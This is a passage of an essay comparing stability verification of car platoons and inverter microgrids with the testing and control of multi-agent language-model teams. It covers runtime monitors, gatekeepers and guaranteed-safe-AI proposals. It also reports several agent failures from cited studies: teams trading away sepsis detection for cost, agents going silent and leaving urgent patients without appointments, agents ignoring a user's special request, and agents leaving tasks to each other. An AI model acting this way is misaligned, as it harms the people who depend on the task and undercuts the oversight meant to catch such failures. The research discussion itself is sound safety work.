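A car in a platoon responds to the car ahead, which usually doesn't respond to the car behind, but a power line affects the inverters at both ends. Checking only the new cars when they join the back of a platoon cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds for five cars. That shortcut doesn't apply to an inverter whose neighbours respond to it.

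### Testing behaviour from outside

Researchers tested seven production cars without seeing any of the carmakers' code and found that all seven amplified disturbances. They could do this because string stability can be defined in one sentence and concerns two speeds that anyone can measure. An inverter's frequency is just as easy to measure.

Most learned systems have no requirement this short. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example from ordinary software. A programmer can specify that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but nobody can fully specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of innocent requests. That specification would have to describe everything in the outside world that could break.

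A requirement can be worth testing even if it doesn't cover every harm. String stability doesn't rule out collisions, but regulators would still learn something useful from testing it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested language-model agents in a similar way. In one of its simulations, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. The agents succeed if the urgent patient gets an appointment by a deadline and the patient who loses that slot gets another. A program can check both conditions from the clinic's records, without access to the model's internals.

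Such tests cover much less for agents than for cars. A tester can vary the size and frequency of a speed disturbance step by step, and a car's response between two steps is usually close to its response at those steps. Requests in ordinary language have no comparable order, so results from 24 clinic scenarios don't establish limits on what the agents might do in another scenario. The claim holds for any system with a measurable outcome, but the authority also needs a way to describe the range of conditions that a passed test covers.

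### Parts that pass alone

In a line of four locally stable cars, gentle braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable problem in teams of agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

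The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even a perfect program that treated only 27 of those would cost $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost. In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents.

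With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing the single agent, or testing the team on a different task, would not have predicted these results.

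Similar agents can also get in each other's way even when they aren't working as a team. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that saw a correct record of one success completed more jobs but still left capacity unused. They could not see one another's choices, so they weren't copying each other.

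Connected systems are hard to test in practice because there are so many combinations. Twenty car models can form 25.6 billion different strings of eight cars. Testing AI agents also takes a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once, with a team using Claude Opus 5, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

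Engineers can avoid most of these tests by using control theory to find a condition on each part that guarantees the behaviour of the whole. If every car with the simple ACC law passes the energy test, any mixture of them damps speed disturbances, so 20 tests replace 25.6 billion. *Distributed Small-Signal Stability Conditions for Inverter-Based Unbalanced Microgrids* (2020) reviews conditions of this kind that engineers can check at each inverter separately.

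*Identification of Stability Regions in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (Gorbunov, Peng and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates a limit for the whole network. The limit depends on the ratio of resistance to reactance in the power lines but not on how the lines connect the inverters. The computing effort hardly grows with the number of inverters, whereas searching every combination of droop gains would be impractical.

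Zhou and colleagues shorten training and verification by reusing certificates. Training and verifying ten inverters from scratch did not finish in four hours. With reuse, it took about 15 minutes for ten inverters and 18 minutes for fifty. Reuse depends on many inverters having the same equations and arrangement of neighbours, which may not be true in a network that has grown over decades. *Stability of Multi-Microgrids* (2021) notes that adding power lines may reduce the stability margin, so an approval that lists only the inverters and not the connections would be incomplete.

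Neither of the two studies of agent teams gives a condition that would make a team safe if each agent met it. Until someone finds one, an authority could approve only specific teams, each with a stated model, number of agents, division of work and set of instructions. The claim that connected systems need their own tests is therefore strongest for agents.

### Approving a fallback for the moment it takes over

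An ordinary ACC can work well at its usual gap and still cause a crash if it takes over when the car is 0.6 seconds behind the one ahead. A similar fault appeared in the clinic simulation. When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra could not message each other, they often stopped responding. After five empty replies in a row, the surrounding software retired the agent for the rest of the session.

That rule is harmless if the agent's patient never calls again, but some patients called back. Retired agents left 75 calls unanswered, including calls from at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment by the deadline.

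The usual fallback for a language model is to refuse a request. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that refusing can itself be dangerous, for instance if a model is steering a car towards an obstacle. They propose judging a state by what the system could still do from there:

safety margin = the largest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest distance from failure at any later time

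Distances count as negative once the system has failed. If the margin is negative, no fallback can prevent failure. In the earlier braking calculation, a car without radio was 15 metres behind its leader but needed a gap of 37.5 metres. Its margin was therefore −22.5 metres, so improving the software that takes over after the reaction time would not help.

Pandya and colleagues train one program to estimate the margin and another to return the system to safety. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, this approach detected danger more reliably than filters trained on text labels or on the immediate result of an action. However, the case for runtime assurance depended on a monitor and backup simple enough to verify. Both of these programs are learned, so an assessor would still have to establish that they can be trusted.

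Some systems have no safe fallback from certain states. The authority can then require the system to avoid those states in normal operation, which for a car means keeping a longer gap. If the system can't do its job without entering them, the main controller has to meet the full safety standard without credit for a fallback.

A fallback can also be safe when one unit uses it but unsafe when several do, as when a whole string of cars loses radio contact at once. The same problem can arise in a microgrid. Suppose ten equal inverters each run at 80 per cent of capacity, and an inverter disconnects itself when it detects a fault. After one disconnects, the others run at 89 per cent. After two, the others have no spare capacity, and losing a third would push the rest to 114 per cent.

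Zhou and colleagues did not test what happens when inverters lose contact with each other. In their later work on collision avoidance, they let each robot's neighbours change as robots move in and out of communication range. This is closer to real conditions, but it doesn't cover a link that fails between two robots still in range.

### What a proof is worth

The certificate for a platoon covers a particular model of the cars within stated limits. Some researchers want similar guarantees for much more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes an approach that needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

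Leading supporters accept that such a proof depends on its assumptions. Nora Ammann directs a research programme on the idea at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that as automated proof improves, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore audit with particular care.

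Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, is more sceptical in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can give cautious bounds instead of exact predictions. For example, it can give 50 degrees as an upper bound on a temperature without predicting the exact value. If the bound is correct, a proof that relies on it is valid too.

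More cautious assumptions about the leader require a longer gap. At 25 metres per second, a follower that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of 5 metres if its leader brakes no harder than it does. If the leader might brake at 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 18 metres. An engineer who knew nothing about the leader would have to assume it could stop instantly, which requires 57 metres. All three safety proofs would be valid, but the last would make a short-gap system pointless.

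The disagreement is mainly about how often people know enough to avoid that last situation. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 proposal, thinks the approach suits well-understood, closed domains and calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models would be useful beyond them. Another asks how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Carmakers can measure brakes and set a defensible limit, but a cautious model of how people react to persuasive text might have to allow almost any reaction, and almost no output could then be proved safe.

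The claim therefore holds despite the objection, but proofs still have value because an assessor can use them to identify which assumptions to check. That value depends on whether anyone can check those assumptions.

### Responsibility without the means to act

Regulators rely on the driver to supervise ACC, but a driver can't react in time at CACC's short gaps. The British truck trial likewise relied on drivers to respond to motorcycles the system didn't detect, but didn't show that they could do so in time.

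The case for keeping a human in charge is still strong. People notice dangers that nobody thought to include in a specification, and drivers in the German truck trial sometimes overrode the system. Removing the drivers without improving the system would probably have made the trucks less safe. But having a human supervisor is evidence of safety only if tests show that the person has enough time, information and authority to prevent harm.

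The sepsis experiment indirectly supports this. When Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, the team still did worse than a single agent. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with power to change any file, usually worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

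Across the models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. Records of the agents' work suggest why. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they noticed fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the gap fell to 4 points. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term from 1960s research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

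The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour and the link was weaker in the news task. The safety lead was also a language model, so the experiment can't show how a human supervisor would perform. For drivers, the reaction-time calculation is still much better evidence.

### Where agent teams stop resembling cars

Some failures in agent teams look like radio faults. Paliskara and colleagues had personal-assistant agents place a shared food order or make a group booking in which one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but it received the request before acting in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. When the request hadn't arrived in time, the agent was much less likely to honour it.

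The researchers then reran failed cases with a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agent honoured the request in 73 per cent of the reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the check. An equivalent check in CACC would prevent the controller from keeping a short gap without a recent message.

But an engineer can calculate in advance how the example CACC car will respond without messages, whereas the effect of removing the agents' message channel varied with the task. When agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with the channel and 7 per cent without it. In the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70 per cent of cases with the channel and 81 per cent without it.

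The teams of agents also have no adjustment as reliable as the time gap. In the simple ACC formula, lengthening the gap always brings the car closer to passing the energy test. Adding a leader improved results when agents shared a computing budget, but letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference for the personal assistants.

The largest difference is that a string of cars fails because each follower responds too much, while in the computing-budget task many agents did not respond at all. As teams using Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents can leave a task to each other in a way that cars can't leave braking to other cars. String stability compares a follower's disturbance with its leader's, and this failure has no growing disturbance to measure.

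The general lesson about testing connected systems therefore applies to agents, but the formulas and pass marks for string stability do not. The details of an approved team of agents would also need tighter control, because rewording an instruction can change the team's behavior, as adding one sentence did in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

### Can control theory handle general AI?

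In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Most alignment research, Perrier argues, tests particular models and lacks the formal guarantees that engineers expect of other technologies. To the objection that such guarantees are infeasible for language models, Perrier answers that stochastic control, which deals with random systems, can provide limits that hold with high probability.

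Perrier's worked example treats a safety score for a language model's output as a weighted sum of the model's internal parameters plus random noise. This makes the mathematics manageable, but real language models are not linear. A linear approximation failed to capture how the platoon controller responded to large speed changes, and that network was far smaller than any modern language model. Like other proofs, probabilistic limits are unreliable if the mathematical model behind them is wrong.

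*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) takes a more modest approach to language models that help control physical systems, treating their error as an outside disturbance so that engineers can use the methods they already apply to wind or sensor noise. As with the platoon certificate, the guarantee depends on knowing how large the disturbance can be. If the language model only chooses a target speed, ordinary software can limit the disturbance by rejecting values outside a set range. There is no obvious way to set such a limit when the model gives advice in free text.

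Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can verify the models directly, because even a small language model has a few billion parameters. That is over 100,000 times as many as the traffic-smoothing network on Interstate 24. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, agrees that verifying today's language models this way is unlikely to be practical. He instead proposes a "gatekeeper", a simple program that blocks an AI's output unless it comes with a proof that the output meets a specification.

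*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents a more fundamental obstacle. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under those definitions, a system that people trust to be safe can't be generally intelligent, because some problems will be easy for a human but impossible for the system. This result has little bearing on a cruise controller, which doesn't need to match humans at everything. It also depends on strict definitions, and the paper says that real systems may use more practical ones.

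ARIA's programme originally concentrated on controlling physical systems, but ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) describes a broader set of tools for checking software, hardware and groups of agents. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and the faster results possible in software, so it doesn't show that the methods failed on physical systems. By May 2026, the programme was focusing first on cybersecurity, and Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

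Gatekeepers work best where people can replace an impossible specification with a short one. Hatfield-Dodds criticised a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which is far beyond current biology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only need to check each order against a list approved by a biosafety board. The drawback is that it would refuse every harmless sequence not yet on the list. The network in the Nissans on Interstate 24 was similarly restricted to settings that the car already offered. Control theory is more useful when a general AI is limited to a narrow set of actions like this than when it can output anything.
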